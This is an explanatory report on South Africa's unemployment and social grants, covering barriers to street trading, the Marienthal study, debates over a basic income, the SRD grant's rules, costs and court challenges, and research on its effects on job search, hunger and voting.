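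Licensing may be another barrier to street trading. In 1993 parliament let municipalities make their own rules for street traders, and in the big cities breaking them is a crime. Cape Town has 5,500 trading bays. To get one, a person must register online, upload documents, including a sworn statement that they are unemployed, and apply for a particular bay. An automated system scores the applications, and the top-scoring applicant then attends an interview, pays a fee and takes a course on the rules, which allow at most two people to work at a bay.

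City officials estimated that about 8,000 people still traded outside the official bays, mostly in townships. In Delft, a township on the edge of the city, the number of very small businesses doubled between 2010 and 2015. The rules seem to push traders towards poorer customers more than they stop them from trading. Their overall effect is hard to judge, however, because the researchers relied partly on written answers from only five Cape Town officials. Other governments treat traders at least as harshly. Zimbabwe's government demolished stalls and markets across the country's cities in 2005, and the country still has a very large informal economy.

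Distance makes the effect of the rules worse, because a township trader must either pay to travel to a richer area or stay at home and sell to neighbours who have little money. Fares also keep some people from low-paid jobs, according to allAfrica's *South Africa's Jobs Crisis*. But wage jobs are not unusually scarce, so distance can help explain why trading is only if it is harder on traders than on employees. That is plausible, since traders must carry their goods and cannot count on earning the fare back that day.

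Crime surely discourages some people from trading, because a trader who keeps cash on hand is easy to rob. But it cannot explain much of the difference from Mexico, which has both severe violent crime and many street vendors.

Supermarket chains have opened many branches in and around townships since the 1990s, and they can undercut small shops by buying in bulk. This could help explain the shortage of informal retail, but not why South Africa also has so few informal builders and drivers. A lack of capital could hold back nearly every kind of business, but people in much poorer countries start trading with less.

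Migrants from countries such as Somalia, Ethiopia and Bangladesh complicate all these explanations. They run many of the small grocery shops in townships, often despite violent attacks, and they face the same crime, competition from supermarkets and customers with little money as everyone else. Many of them buy stock together and borrow from people they know from home. Their success suggests that experience and business contacts matter a good deal, and apartheid made both hard for Black South Africans to acquire.

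Using survey data from the 1990s, the economists Geeta Kingdon and John Knight found that unemployed people were poorer and less satisfied with life than people in informal work, so it is unlikely that most chose to live off their families instead of trading. City rules and distance together look like the best explanation for why more of them don't trade, because they keep poor traders away from customers with money. But Asmal and colleagues do not measure how much each cause explains.

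Even if more people found informal work, they might not earn good incomes. Harambee's *Breaking Barriers* (2025), a report by a South African youth employment organisation, classes 73% of informal businesses as "survivalist", meaning their owners are trying to get by and have little prospect of expanding.

### What work means to people who have none

The study of Marienthal, an Austrian factory village, is still the most detailed account of a whole community without work. When the researchers arrived at the end of 1931, about three quarters of the 478 families had nobody in regular work. Most lived on unemployment relief, which shrank and eventually ran out. After losing their jobs, residents read less and withdrew from politics.

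The researchers collected diaries, meal records and school essays, and watched people walk down the main street. Most of the men stopped at least twice, while few of the women did, because the women still had a household to run. When asked about their day, many men could not remember what they had done between getting up and going to bed.

The researchers judged about seven in ten families to be "resigned". These families kept their homes in order and cared for their children but made no plans and expected nothing. A smaller group had given up altogether. Attitudes followed income closely. Among the families studied in most detail, the "unbroken" had an average of 34 schillings a month per adult or the equivalent in children, and the apathetic had 19. This suggests that much of the withdrawal came from poverty rather than from joblessness itself.

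Marienthal had been a lively socialist village with a strong labour movement, so the mobilisation account would have predicted protest there if anywhere, but there was no revolt. Austria as a whole was still unstable. Its chancellor shut down parliament in 1933, and a short civil war followed in 1934.

Even young South Africans who have never had a job often think people should earn their income. In *Labour, laziness and distribution*, Dawson and Fouksman (2020) report on fieldwork in an informal settlement, a neighbourhood of mostly self-built shacks. They wanted to know why poor people with little or no work were often reluctant to separate income from labour, even though they would gain most from a basic income.

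The young men Dawson and Fouksman met talked a great deal about laziness, even though they themselves were out of work in a place with few jobs. They used the word in different, often contradictory ways. Dawson and Fouksman connect this talk to ideas about what a man should be, what he owes his relatives and what a citizen can expect from the state. A man who hopes to become a provider may not want to be told to settle for a monthly payment.

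Bernard Dubbeld described a similar unease in *How social security becomes social insecurity* (2013), based on fieldwork in a village in KwaZulu-Natal. Many households depended on grants, but residents also spoke of them as part of what had gone wrong in the village. A man's wages had once allowed him to pay bridewealth, marry and head a household. Grants, which went mostly to old people and to women caring for children, could feed a family but did not give an unemployed man that position.

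These beliefs could affect stability in two ways. People who think the unemployed are lazy will tend to blame themselves or their neighbours, which makes anger at the government less likely. But people who think a decent life requires a job may see a grant as a poor substitute and keep demanding work that the economy does not provide. Fieldwork in one settlement and one village cannot show which effect is larger. Some of the young men may also have condemned laziness because it seemed the respectable thing to say to a researcher.

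### Income as a rightful share

James Ferguson, an anthropologist at Stanford University, argues in *Give a Man a Fish* (2015) that societies like South Africa should stop waiting for full employment. The title comes from the proverb that it is better to teach a man to fish than to give him a fish. Ferguson replies that teaching a man to fish won't get him a job if the fishing industry needs no more workers.

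Ferguson starts by observing that most people everywhere, including children, pensioners and shareholders, get at least some of what they need without working for it. In southern Africa, poor people put a lot of effort into getting a share of other people's income, for example by keeping up ties with relatives who have jobs. Ferguson calls this "distributive labour", and he includes ugly forms of it, such as theft and beating up old people for their money. He also argues that depending on others is normal and that many people seek it out, because belonging to somebody is better than being on one's own.

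He then asks who owns a country's wealth. Following the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin, he treats the whole apparatus of production as an inheritance from earlier generations, who built it with their work, inventions and suffering. He argues that because everyone has inherited it, everyone is entitled to part of what it produces, much as a shareholder is entitled to a dividend. Ferguson calls this a "rightful share". The payment would be neither a wage nor charity, so nobody would have to work for it or feel grateful for it. He therefore supports a basic income. Paying everyone is also practical, he adds, because a state cannot test people's incomes if it does not know what they earn.

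In Antipode's *Book Review Symposium*, five scholars reviewed Ferguson's book mostly favorably but raised several difficulties. The economist Maliha Safri asked why rich people should get a basic income. She also worried that free-market libertarians would use it as an excuse to close public services, and that companies would take the money back by raising prices. Ferguson answered that cash should come on top of health care, schooling and housing. He accepted that high prices could cancel out the benefit of the payments, and took this as a reason to fight over how markets work.

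Colin Marx, who studies urban development, pointed out that somebody still has to produce the wealth. If it comes from ordinary capitalist firms, a politics of sharing depends on those firms and may not change much. Ferguson thought that if citizens could claim part of the output as owners, the system would no longer be entirely capitalist. That answers what to call the system but does not explain how citizens would get the firms' owners to give up the money.

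Deciding who counts as a shareholder, and so receives a dividend, is a harder problem. Katharine McKinnon, a geographer, noted that Ferguson's book relies on treating the nation as the company. Ferguson would like people to have a claim simply because they are present in a place, but he conceded that politics still depends heavily on citizenship. In South Africa, where many people already resent migrants, the idea that national wealth belongs to its rightful owners could easily become a reason to exclude foreigners.

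Katherine Gibson, another geographer, objected that a young person without work loses more than income, because society also denies them a recognised way to contribute. She hoped that people would pool their payments to start businesses and cooperatives. Ferguson saw some signs of this in a small basic income trial in Namibia, but warned that money could also cause jealousy and conflict.

Ferguson suggests that people may see a grant as a rightful share, but says that research has to establish whether they do. The fieldwork is mostly evidence against the idea. The men in Dawson and Fouksman's study, who would have had the strongest reason to claim a share, often insisted that money should come from work. Alaska, which pays its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth, shows that people can come to see such payments as theirs by right, but Alaskans did not have to give up the hope of a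 job in exchange.

Surveys also find strong support for work. Unemployment has ranked at or near the top when the polling network Afrobarometer asks South Africans which problems the government should address. In *Social Assistance and Dependency in South Africa* (2010), Rebecca Surender, Michael Noble and colleagues used a national attitudes survey and group discussions to test the common claim that grants make people stop wanting jobs. They found no such culture of dependency. Grant recipients valued paid work highly, and it was mainly the shortage of jobs that kept them out of it.

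People can want both a job and a grant, and most people in the household surveys would be worse off without both. They prefer work partly because the SRD grant is worth less than a tenth of a full-time minimum wage. We can therefore learn little from their answers about how they would feel about a basic income large enough to live on, which South Africa has never paid.

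## Social grants, who is paid and what it costs

South Africa pays a monthly grant to about three quarters of its older people and for more than half of its children. Until 2020 it paid nothing to healthy adults who could not find work. Around eight million of them now get the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant of R370 a month. In February 2026 the president promised to make that grant permanent, but the government was fighting a court order that would have extended it to many more people.

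### The main grants

The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) runs the grant system. Nearly every grant has a means test, so applicants must show that their income and assets are below a limit. Kelly's *Everything you need to know about social grants*, a guide from the Cape Town news agency GroundUp, gives the 2026 amounts and rules. Most of the figures for the number of grants come from GroundUp's *Sassa to Spend R290-Billion On Social Grants This Year* (2026).

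| Grant | Rand a month | Who qualifies | Grants paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old-age grant | Up to 2,400 (2,420 from age 75) | People aged 60 or over who pass the means test | 4.2 million |
| Disability grant | Up to 2,400 | Disabled adults aged 18 to 59 who pass the means test | 1.1 million |
| Child support grant | 580 per child | Caregivers of children under 18 who earn up to R5,800 a month if single, or R11,600 jointly if married | 12.3 million |
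| Care dependency grant | 2,400 | Caregivers of disabled children who need full-time care | 0.2 million |
| Foster child grant | 1,300 | Foster parents, with no means test | 0.2 million |
| SRD grant | 370 | Unemployed adults aged 18 to 59 with less than R624 a month | 8.2 million |

People who already have a grant and need a full-time carer can also get a grant-in-aid of R580. The war veterans' grant had seven recipients left in March 2025.

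In 2025, a single caregiver could earn up to R23,100 a month and still pass the means test for the care dependency grant, but only up to R5,600 for the child support grant, according to Children Count's *Quick info*. The income limit for the SRD grant is far lower than either.

Most grant spending goes to older people and children. The old-age grant accounted for 40% of spending in 2024/25 and the child support grant for 32%, according to figures in SASSA's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025). The SRD grant made up about a third of all grants but 13% of spending.

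### Twenty-six million grants or people?

In March 2025, SASSA was paying 19,255,361 regular grants to 13,543,802 people. There were fewer people than grants mainly because a mother or grandmother often collects money for several children. Counts of grants are often reported as counts of people. News reports often say that about 26 million South Africans receive grants, and SASSA's chief executive, Matlou (2026), in *What lessons can a SETA learn from lead agencies?*, spoke of "over 19 million South Africans" and about eight million more on the SRD grant.

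Counting only the people who collect grants leaves out the children the money is meant for. There were 18.7 million regular grants, nearly all for different people, excluding the grant-in-aid, which goes to people who already have another grant. Another 9.2 million adults had been approved for the SRD grant that month. So "26 million" is about right for the number of people the grants are meant for, and it agrees with Stats SA's household survey, in which 39.4% of the population benefited from a grant in 2023. But fewer than 23 million people were collecting money, and possibly far fewer, because a mother can collect child support and the SRD grant at the same time.

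### Why healthy adults got nothing

South Africa's lack of grants for healthy working-age adults is older than apartheid. Parliament created old-age pensions in 1928 for white people and for those the state classed as Coloured, and in 1944 it extended smaller pensions to Black Africans. It assumed that healthy adults would work. The state made this true for poor white men by hiring them on the railways and in other public enterprises. Officials assumed that Black workers who lost their jobs could live off family land in the rural reserves, long after much of that land had become too crowded to feed them.

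The government made pensions equal for all races in 1993 and introduced the child support grant in 1998, but it added nothing for the unemployed. In 2002 a government-appointed committee under Viviene Taylor, a social policy scholar, recommended a basic income of R100 a month. The cabinet turned it down. Ministers thought it would cost too much and argued that adults who could work should have jobs instead. The government expanded its public works schemes, but these offered mostly short-term jobs, and far too few for the number of unemployed people.

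### What the state spends

The government spent R57 billion on grants in 2006/07 (R156 billion in today's money) and expects to spend just under R290 billion in 2026/27. That is a real increase of about 86%, and almost all of it comes from paying more people. The old-age grant was R820 in 2006, or R2,394 in 2026 prices, so pensioners get almost the same today. The number of regular grants rose from 12 million to 18 million, growing particularly fast between 2009 and 2012, when the government extended child support to older children. The SRD grant later added more recipients.

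Grants made up 11.2% of government spending in 2006/07, and GroundUp gives the same percentage today. As a share of GDP, they rose from 2.8% in 2006/07 to 3.6% in 2025/26. Both can be true only if total government spending grew faster than the economy:

2.8 ÷ 0.112 = 25% of GDP in 2006/07

3.6 ÷ 0.112 = 32% of GDP in 2025/26

Other spending has grown as fast as grants, so grants have not crowded it out. But the government borrowed to pay for much of the growth in spending, and its debt has risen from under 30% of GDP in 2008 to more than 75%. The money for grants has not run out, contrary to Moeletsi Mbeki's forecast, but the state will find it hard to keep expanding them.

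The Treasury now expects the number of regular grants to fall to 17.1 million by 2029/30 as SASSA checks recipients more strictly.

### A temporary grant that stayed

President Cyril Ramaphosa announced the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant in April 2020, during South Africa's first COVID-19 lockdown. It was supposed to pay R350 a month to eight million people for six months. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checked each application against tax, student aid and unemployment insurance records to find applicants with other income. By the end of May, 6.3 million people had submitted valid applications, but SASSA had paid only 116,867 of them. It rejected 2.1 million people because their names were in the unemployment insurance database, and later said that up to 85% of those rejections may have been wrong, according to GroundUp.

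The grant lapsed in April 2021 and returned after the riots that July. In April 2022 the government gave it a new legal basis, made everyone reapply, and began checking applicants' bank accounts every month. Anyone who received R350 or more could lose the grant. The Department of Social Development, which sets grant policy, said it had introduced the test to stay within a budget of R44 billion. That was enough for 10.5 million people, but only 5.2 million passed. In August the department raised the limit to R624, then the food poverty line, and by October SASSA was paying about 7.5 million people.

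The limit has been R624 ever since. The grant itself has risen once, to R370 in April 2024. If it had kept pace with the old-age grant since 2020, it would now be about R450.

Two campaign groups, the Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ) and #PayTheGrants, challenged the SRD grant's rules in court. The constitution gives people who cannot support themselves a right to social assistance, which the state must expand over time within its available resources. In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria found that several of the rules violated the constitution. He ordered the government to accept applications in person, stop counting gifts and one-off payments as income, and raise both the grant and the income limit over time. The government appealed, and by late November 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal had not ruled.

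In his State of the Nation Address in February 2026, Ramaphosa said the grant would become a permanent "livelihoods" grant. The budget that month extended it only to March 2027. In October the finance minister, Enoch Godongwana, extended it to March 2028 but did not mention Ramaphosa's promise, GroundUp reported. He said the government would use a new data platform to link recipients to jobs and training.

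The planned replacement is called Basic Income Support. It would go only to unemployed adults of working age, so it is not a basic income despite its name. The cabinet first saw a draft in November 2024 and asked for stronger links to employment. A revised version was ready by November 2026, but the Treasury "insisted" that the department wait for the appeal judgment, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The department still hoped to take it to the cabinet by the end of March 2027. Parliament would also have to amend the Social Assistance Act.

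The delay matters because the government funds the SRD grant one year at a time and can end it by not renewing it. A permanent grant would need its own allocation in every future budget.

### How eligible people miss out

*The pitfalls of poverty targeting*, by IEJ researchers Baduza, Howson and colleagues (2025), cites an estimate that 17 to 18 million adults qualify for the SRD grant, while the budget covers about 8.5 million. Even if everyone SASSA approved in March 2025 qualified, about half of those eligible were not getting the grant. The estimate may be too high, since people tend to leave casual earnings out of surveys, but it would have to be millions too high for the budget to cover everyone eligible.

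To find out how people miss out on the grant, the researchers surveyed 900 poor adults who had not received it in at least one of the three months from December 2023 to February 2024. They checked each person's reported income against the official rules and found that, on average, 75.9% qualified in a given month, but only 10.3% of those who qualified got the money. The researchers deliberately chose people who had missed payments, so these figures are useful for showing where things go wrong but do not apply to all applicants.

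The first barrier is the application, which is available only online and in English. Applicants need a bank account and regular use of a smartphone with a camera. About a fifth of South Africans had no internet access in 2023. Among those surveyed who had never received the grant, a quarter had not applied, and most of them would have qualified.

The bank check stops many more. A computer adds up all the money that enters the applicant's account in a month, and SASSA rejects the application if the total is over R624. The check does not distinguish wages from loans or other people's money. One rejected applicant had let her mother, who sewed clothes for church members, receive payments through her account. Another had received money from a sister to travel to a job interview. The fuller results, in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* (Howson, Baduza and colleagues,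 2025), show that 71% of rejections were for "alternative income". The researchers judged about three quarters of the rejections on means to be wrong.

This check works especially badly in a country where unemployed people live on money from relatives. If a working brother sends his sister R700 for the household's food, she fails it, even though the family has no more money than before. Women were more likely than men to be wrongly rejected, possibly because payments to support their children go through their accounts.

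On average, 44.5% of approved grants in the survey also went unpaid each month. Some people could not complete the facial recognition check, which requires a newer identity card. Replacing the old green identity book with one cost R140, or 40% of a month's grant. Most of those surveyed had appealed against a rejection at least once, but only 5.3% had ever won. Applicants cannot submit new evidence on appeal, so SASSA repeats the check that led to the rejection.

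The survey relies on self-reported income, and the IEJ is one of the groups suing the government. Still, SASSA's admission about the 2020 rejections shows that mistakes on this scale are possible. The sample was also younger and better educated than actual applicants, so the survey may understate the trouble older people have with online forms.

Baduza and colleagues think these barriers keep the number of recipients within the budget. The rules let the government stop payments when the money runs out, but it has apparently never done so, and officially it rejects applicants only for not qualifying. There is good evidence that the barriers kept numbers within the budget in 2022, when the department openly used the bank test to save money, but this is harder to show for later years.

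The government's lawyers defended the system before the Supreme Court of Appeal in August 2026. They said about 15 million people were on it and processing them by hand would cause "administrative paralysis", GroundUp reported. They also pointed to self-help kiosks at SASSA offices and said people could appeal if a database was out of date. One judge asked why people too poor to buy a phone could not get help at an office.

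There has been real fraud too. In 2024 two computer science students at Stellenbosch University found that criminals were applying in the names of people who had just turned 18. SASSA responded with more identity checks, and many genuine recipients then struggled to pass them.

### What a grant would cost

A little arithmetic gives the cost of any grant for adults. The total cost is the number of adults paid multiplied by the yearly payment. Dividing that by GDP, and then dividing both parts by the number of adults, gives

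cost as a share of GDP = share of adults paid × (payment ÷ GDP per adult)

A grant worth 5% of GDP per adult costs 5% of GDP if every adult gets it, in South Africa or in Switzerland. A country's wealth therefore affects the cost as a share of GDP only by changing the size of the payment relative to GDP per adult.

If R290 billion is still about 3.6% of GDP, South Africa's GDP is roughly R8 trillion. With about 43 million adults, that is R186,000 a year per adult, or R15,500 a month. The table applies the rule to the SRD grant and to two possible universal adult grants, one of R370 a month and one at the food poverty line of R777 a month.

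| Grant | Share of adults paid | Payment as a share of GDP per adult | Cost as a share of GDP | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRD grant, 8.2 million people | 19% | 2.4% | 0.5% | R36 billion |
| R370 for every adult | 100% | 2.4% | 2.4% | R191 billion |
| R777 for every adult | 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% | R401 billion |

The first result is close to the R35.6 billion the government has budgeted for the SRD grant. Paying every adult R777 would cost more than all current grants combined.

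These figures overstate how much new money the state would need. Either universal grant would replace the SRD grant, saving 0.5% of GDP. Leaving out people on old-age and disability grants, who already get more than R777, would cut the cost by about an eighth. The state could also take the money back from well-paid people through income tax, but it would have to raise their tax rates, which is a serious obstacle. In 2025 the government withdrew a value-added tax increase of just half a percentage point after some of its coalition partners opposed it.

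### The Treasury and its critics

The Treasury told the appeal court that it also wanted to help more people but could not afford to. Its lawyer, Gilbert Marcus, argued that borrowing is only "deferred taxation" and that extra money for the SRD grant would have to come from other spending. He also said that elected politicians should decide how to divide the budget, and that the High Court had gone too far by deciding for them. *Sassa SRD grant* (Nemakonde, 2026) reports the finance minister's position that growth and jobs are a more sustainable answer than larger grants.

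Marcus estimated that the campaigners' demands would cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, or about 1.2% to 1.7% of GDP, depending on how far the grant and the income limit rose. In October GroundUp reported a lower Treasury estimate of R74 billion if the High Court's ruling stands, with between 3 million and 13 million more people qualifying. The estimates vary so much because Twala did not say how far or how fast the grant had to rise.

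Jason Brickhill, the campaigners' lawyer, objected that the Treasury was quoting the largest possible cost when his clients were asking for gradual increases. The R20 increase in 2024 cost about R2 billion a year, less than 1% of the grant budget. Brickhill also pointed out that in 2023 the Department of Social Development had considered a grant of between R430 and R663, and that the Treasury had calculated the cost of the options.

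The campaigners are right about the cost of the next step. Raising the grant to R450 for current recipients would cost about R8 billion a year, or 0.1% of GDP. But if the state also paid everyone thought to be eligible, the cost would rise to about R95 billion. Many campaigners see even that as a step towards a universal basic income, so the Treasury has reason to worry about how far the increases would go.

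National Treasury's own alternative also has a weakness, because the economic growth the Treasury forecasts is unlikely to give most SRD recipients a job. *Budget 2026 Highlights* (2026) forecasts growth of 1.6% in 2026, rising to 2.0% in 2028, and even the much faster growth of the mid-2000s did not end mass unemployment.

The Treasury and the campaigners also disagree about the stricter checks, which the Treasury expects will save R13.1 billion over three years. A Treasury official quoted in The Citizen's *Social grants fraud remains a concern, National Treasury says* called the older grants "very well targeted" and said the main concern was people who should not be receiving grants. Howson (2026), in *SA's R13bn social grant cuts are arbitrary, cruel and economically short-sighted*, replied that the checks exclude people who qualify and that the government was using concern about fraud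 to justify cuts.

By December 2025, SASSA had flagged 291,581 recipients for review. It had cancelled 34,661 grants as a result, which it expected to save R170.7 million by the end of that financial year, SAnews reported. SASSA would have to remove far more people to reach the planned savings, which average R4.4 billion a year. Some of them would be people who claimed fraudulently or whose incomes have risen. If the newer checks are as inaccurate as the SRD bank test appears to be, many others would be entitled to the money.

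## What grants change in hunger, job search, voting and unrest

People who receive the SRD grant are poorer and hungrier than most other South Africans, and fewer of them have jobs. Only people with almost no income qualify for the grant, so these differences don't show that it harms them. To find out what a grant changes, researchers have to estimate what would have happened to the same people without it. They have done this fairly well for job search and employment, less well for hunger and voting, and not at all for unrest in South Africa.

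### Comparing changes instead of levels

Difference-in-differences is a way to estimate an effect when the people who get something were different from the start. It compares the change over time in those people with the change in similar people who do not get it. To take an invented example, suppose that 40% of a group of jobless people are looking for work before they get a grant, and 50% are looking afterwards. In a second group that gets nothing, the share rises from 50% to 55% over the same months, perhaps because a lockdown has ended. The estimated effect of the grant is

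(50 − 40) − (55 − 50) = 5 percentage points

The grant would appear to have reduced job search by 5 points if we compared the two groups only at the end, and to have raised it by 10 points if we looked only at the recipients.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the grant, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can check this directly, but they can check whether the two groups were changing by similar amounts before the grant began.

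Bhorat and Köhler (2024), in *The labour market effects of cash transfers to the unemployed*, applied the method to the first year of the SRD grant. They had unusually good data because Stats SA could not send interviewers to new homes during the pandemic. Instead, each quarter until early 2021, it telephoned many of the people it had interviewed in early 2020. Bhorat and Köhler limited their sample to the 20,536 people aged 18 to 59 who had no work, no other grant and no unemployment insurance.

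Interviewers did not ask about the SRD grant by name, so Bhorat and Köhler treated people who said they received an "other" state grant as SRD recipients. They did this because the number of such people rose from 136 in the first quarter of 2020 to 1,641 in the last, while no other grant grew.

People began receiving the grant at different times, which causes a further problem. Somebody who has had the grant for six months is a poor comparison for a new recipient, because the grant may already have changed what the first person does. Bhorat and Köhler therefore compared new recipients only with people who had not received the grant yet or never did. For people who were first paid in quarter g, the effect in a later quarter t is

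effect(g, t) = (gap between recipients and the comparison group in t) − (the same gap in the quarter before g)

They then averaged these effects across all the groups and quarters.

### More job search and a short-lived gain in work

On average, the grant raised the probability of looking for work by 4.4 percentage points, of trying to start a business by 4.0 points, and of having a job by 6.0 points. Most of the extra jobs were wage jobs. These are large effects for a payment worth about 6% of the median monthly wage, but the gain in employment soon faded. It was 9.3 points in the first quarter that people received the grant, 2.8 in the second and 0.2 in the third. The last two figures are too small to distinguish from zero.

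The pandemic makes these results less certain. The estimated effect on employment for the few people who got the grant in its first weeks is a fall of 38 points, which is hard to believe. This group has little weight in the main average, but giving each quarter equal weight changes the average effect from a gain of 6.0 points to a loss of 8.5.

A second study, by Köhler, Stanwix and Bhorat, covers a more normal period, 2021 and 2022, and also looks at people who lost the grant (*Cash transfers and labour supply under structural unemployment*, 2026; summarised in Econ3x3's *Promises and limits*, 2026). Getting the grant raised job search by 3.4 percentage points, attempts to start a business by 1.5 and employment by 2.2. The gain in employment was 2.6 points in the first quarter and had disappeared by the third.

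Losing the grant had larger effects, cutting job search by 7.1 points and employment by nearly 3. The drop in employment grew over time, leaving people less likely to have work than before they first got the grant.

The most likely explanation is that looking for work costs money. Job-seekers have to pay for taxi fares, mobile data and printed CVs, and someone who tries to sell food at the roadside may lose the money they spent on stock. Even a grant of R350 a month helps with these costs. When the grant stops, people who had been travelling to look for work may have to stay at home.

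The grant also affected other people in the household. When one member got it and searched more for work, unemployed members without a grant searched less. These members searched more when the recipient lost the grant. Köhler and colleagues think families were sensibly cutting back on searches that were unlikely to succeed. But standard economic theory also predicts that people search less when their household has more money, so this is the one result that fits the common fear that grants discourage work. The effect was small, and it concerns looking for jobs rather than turning them down.

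### Why the gain might fade

Köhler and colleagues attribute the fading to a "structural unemployment ceiling". About two thirds of the unemployed were already looking for work. The grant helped a few of them find it quickly, but the rest kept looking in a labour market with too few vacancies, and the barriers to informal trade left them with few alternatives. If people had been out of work mainly because they did not look hard enough, a grant that kept them looking should have kept leading to jobs.

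An experiment by the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Sandra Sequeira, which Bhorat and Köhler cite, supports this account. South African job-seekers who received money for transport searched more at first. When they found no job, they became discouraged and looked closer to home, where jobs were also scarce. They were no more likely to be employed as a result.

The effect may also have faded because some of the first jobs were casual work that ended after a few weeks. People who find a steady job are also supposed to lose the grant, so some of those still receiving it after nine months are people who never found steady work.

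A shortage of jobs would also mean that the grant created less employment than the estimates suggest. Suppose a shop has one vacancy, and a recipient who can afford the fare gets the job before a neighbour who has no grant. Recipients then hold one more job, and everyone else holds one fewer, than they would have without the grant. A difference-in-differences estimate would include this as a benefit of the grant, although the total number of jobs has not changed. The scarcer jobs are, the more of the 2.2 points could be jobs that somebody else would have had. This matters less for people who start their own businesses, but they may take customers from one another.

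Köhler and colleagues want the government to combine the grant with training, public jobs or help for new businesses, and above all to remove barriers to self-employment. They say raising self-employment to the low end of what is typical in middle-income countries would nearly halve unemployment. That estimate assumes that several million new traders could all find customers.

These results are good evidence that the SRD grant does not make recipients stop looking for work. They also suggest that it will do little to end mass unemployment. If the grant makes South Africa more stable, it probably does so by reducing hunger or by changing how people see the government.

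### How much hunger the grant prevents

Most estimates of the grant's effect on poverty come from simulations. Researchers add the grant to the incomes of people in a household survey who should receive it, then count how many rise above the poverty line. Orkin, Goldman and colleagues (2024), in *Proposal for the extension, redesign, and repurposing of the SRD*, estimated that without the grant 15.5 million people, about a quarter of the population, would live below a food poverty line of R760 a month, and that the R370 grant lifts at least 3.8 million of them above it.

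The effect on the depth of poverty is larger. A person living alone on R200 a month has R570 with the grant, which is still below the poverty line, but by R190 instead of R560. Orkin and colleagues estimated that the grant could cut the average shortfall by 48%, from 10.45% of the poverty line to about 5.4%. This average covers the whole population and counts people above the line as having no shortfall.

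In other simulations, the grant also reduced poverty, though by varying amounts. In one that Bhorat and Köhler cite, the poverty rate rose by up to 5.2 percentage points between 2020 and 2021 without the grant, and by up to 3.4 points with it. In another, the grant kept between 2 million and 2.8 million people out of food poverty during the lockdowns.

A simulation usually assumes that a grant changes nothing else, but many unemployed South Africans live on money from relatives, who may send less once the grant arrives. If a brother cuts the amount he sends his sister from R300 a month to R100 when she starts receiving a R370 grant, she is only R170 better off. The brother, who may be poor himself, keeps the other R200.

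Fatch (2025), in *The impact of the social relief & distress grant on poverty*, a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, used households' survey responses from the pandemic instead of a simulation. The survey began with 7,073 participants and included up to five interviews per person. After Fatch adjusted for other differences between households, the grant's effect on poverty was too small to matter in practice and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Before that adjustment, the grant was associated with much less poverty.

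Fatch's result may contradict the simulations less than it seems to. In a household of four, one grant of R350 comes to less than R90 a person. That could buy several days' food without moving the family out of poverty, and a survey of this size could easily miss the effect. Bhorat and Köhler also cite research that links the lapse of the grant in 2021 to a rise in the number of households reporting hunger. The grant almost certainly reduces hunger, but the estimate of 3.8 million people is best read as what it could do if it reached everyone the model assumes and recipients' relatives kept giving them as much as before.

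### A dispute over whether the grant makes people poorer

In two papers published in 2026, the economists Lateef Bello and Dorah Dubihlela found that the SRD grant was associated with a 55.1% fall in household income and with more food insecurity. They suggested that households had come to rely on the grant and neglected other ways of making a living.

In *Flawed methods lead to dangerous conclusions on SRD lifeline* (Econ3x3, 2026), Siyanda Baduza and Kelle Howson, who had earlier studied how eligible people miss out on the grant, criticized the papers. Bello and Dubihlela had used fixed effects, a method that compares each household with its own past, as the study of insurgent attacks did with districts. This removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as a person's talent.

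But a household usually starts receiving the SRD grant because its circumstances have changed. For example, a woman loses her job, her income falls, and she qualifies for R370 a month. Fixed effects cannot remove the effect of the job loss, because it is a change over time. Her income is lower in the months when she receives the grant, so the drop is wrongly counted as an effect of the grant.

Baduza and Howson had other objections too. Stats SA's household survey does not return to the same homes, so Bello and Dubihlela had matched different households by age, province and size and treated each match as one household over time. They had also misread the survey's brackets for total spending as different kinds of goods, so they took households in the lowest bracket, which spend little overall, to be spending more on basic necessities. Finally, the survey has only a yes-or-no question about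 receiving the grant, although many people get it in some months and not in others.

The central objection is right, and Bello and Dubihlela concede in places in their papers that their findings are correlations. Econ3x3 offered them space to reply, but they had not done so when the criticism appeared in August 2026. Baduza and Howson are not neutral, since they have worked for one of the groups suing the government over the grant. They also go too far when they say that the papers' results show the grant should be larger, because these correlations cannot show whether the grant does harm or whether more money would help.

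A milder version of the same objection applies to the studies of job search. People may apply for the grant just after losing work, when they would have started looking for a new job anyway. Bhorat and Köhler reduced this risk by comparing jobless people with other jobless people, and they found no sign that the groups were already diverging before the grant. Their results are therefore much more credible than a comparison that mixes newly unemployed people with workers, but timing could still explain part of the effect.

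### What earlier studies of pensions and child support found

Economists disagreed about how pensions affect employment long before the SRD grant existed. In 2003 Marianne Bertrand and two colleagues found that working-age adults worked less when they lived with a pensioner, but their data left out people who had moved away. Cally Ardington and colleagues included them in a 2009 study and found that pensions increased employment, because the money helped younger relatives leave to look for work while a grandmother cared for their children. Later studies have not settled the question, and one from 2019 again found that pensions reduced employment.

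Results for the child support grant are also mixed. One study found that mothers who received it were more likely to work, while another found that adults living with recipients, particularly women, were less likely to work. The evidence on well-being is more consistent. Studies in Bhorat and Köhler's review found that the older grants improved health, increased school attendance and reduced hunger. The old-age grant is worth more than six times as much as the SRD grant, so its effects on a household are easier to detect.

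### Do grants win votes?

If governments gain support by paying grants, they have a reason to keep paying them, and recipients have a reason to want the same government to survive. In *The unintended consequences of social transfer programs* (2025), Katrina Kosec and Cecilia Hyunjung Mo reviewed nearly 90 studies from six continents on how social transfers affect politics and relations between citizens. The most consistent result, they wrote in The Conversation's *Anti-poverty programmes can change how people see the state and each other* (2026), was that transfers increased support for the politicians in power, especially when people thought the programme was fair and knew the government was behind it. Late payments and unclear rules could have the opposite effect.

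Some programmes built trust between neighbours, while others caused jealousy. Transfers could increase crime or conflict when the money went to better-off households or seemed to help outsiders. Programmes that covered more people caused less resentment than narrowly targeted ones.

The SRD grant has several of the features that Kosec and Mo associate with resentment. It reaches perhaps half of the people who qualify, and one woman can pass the bank check while her equally poor neighbour fails it. Refugees can also receive social grants, and many people in South Africa already resent migrants. Nobody has tested whether the grant causes conflict in this way.

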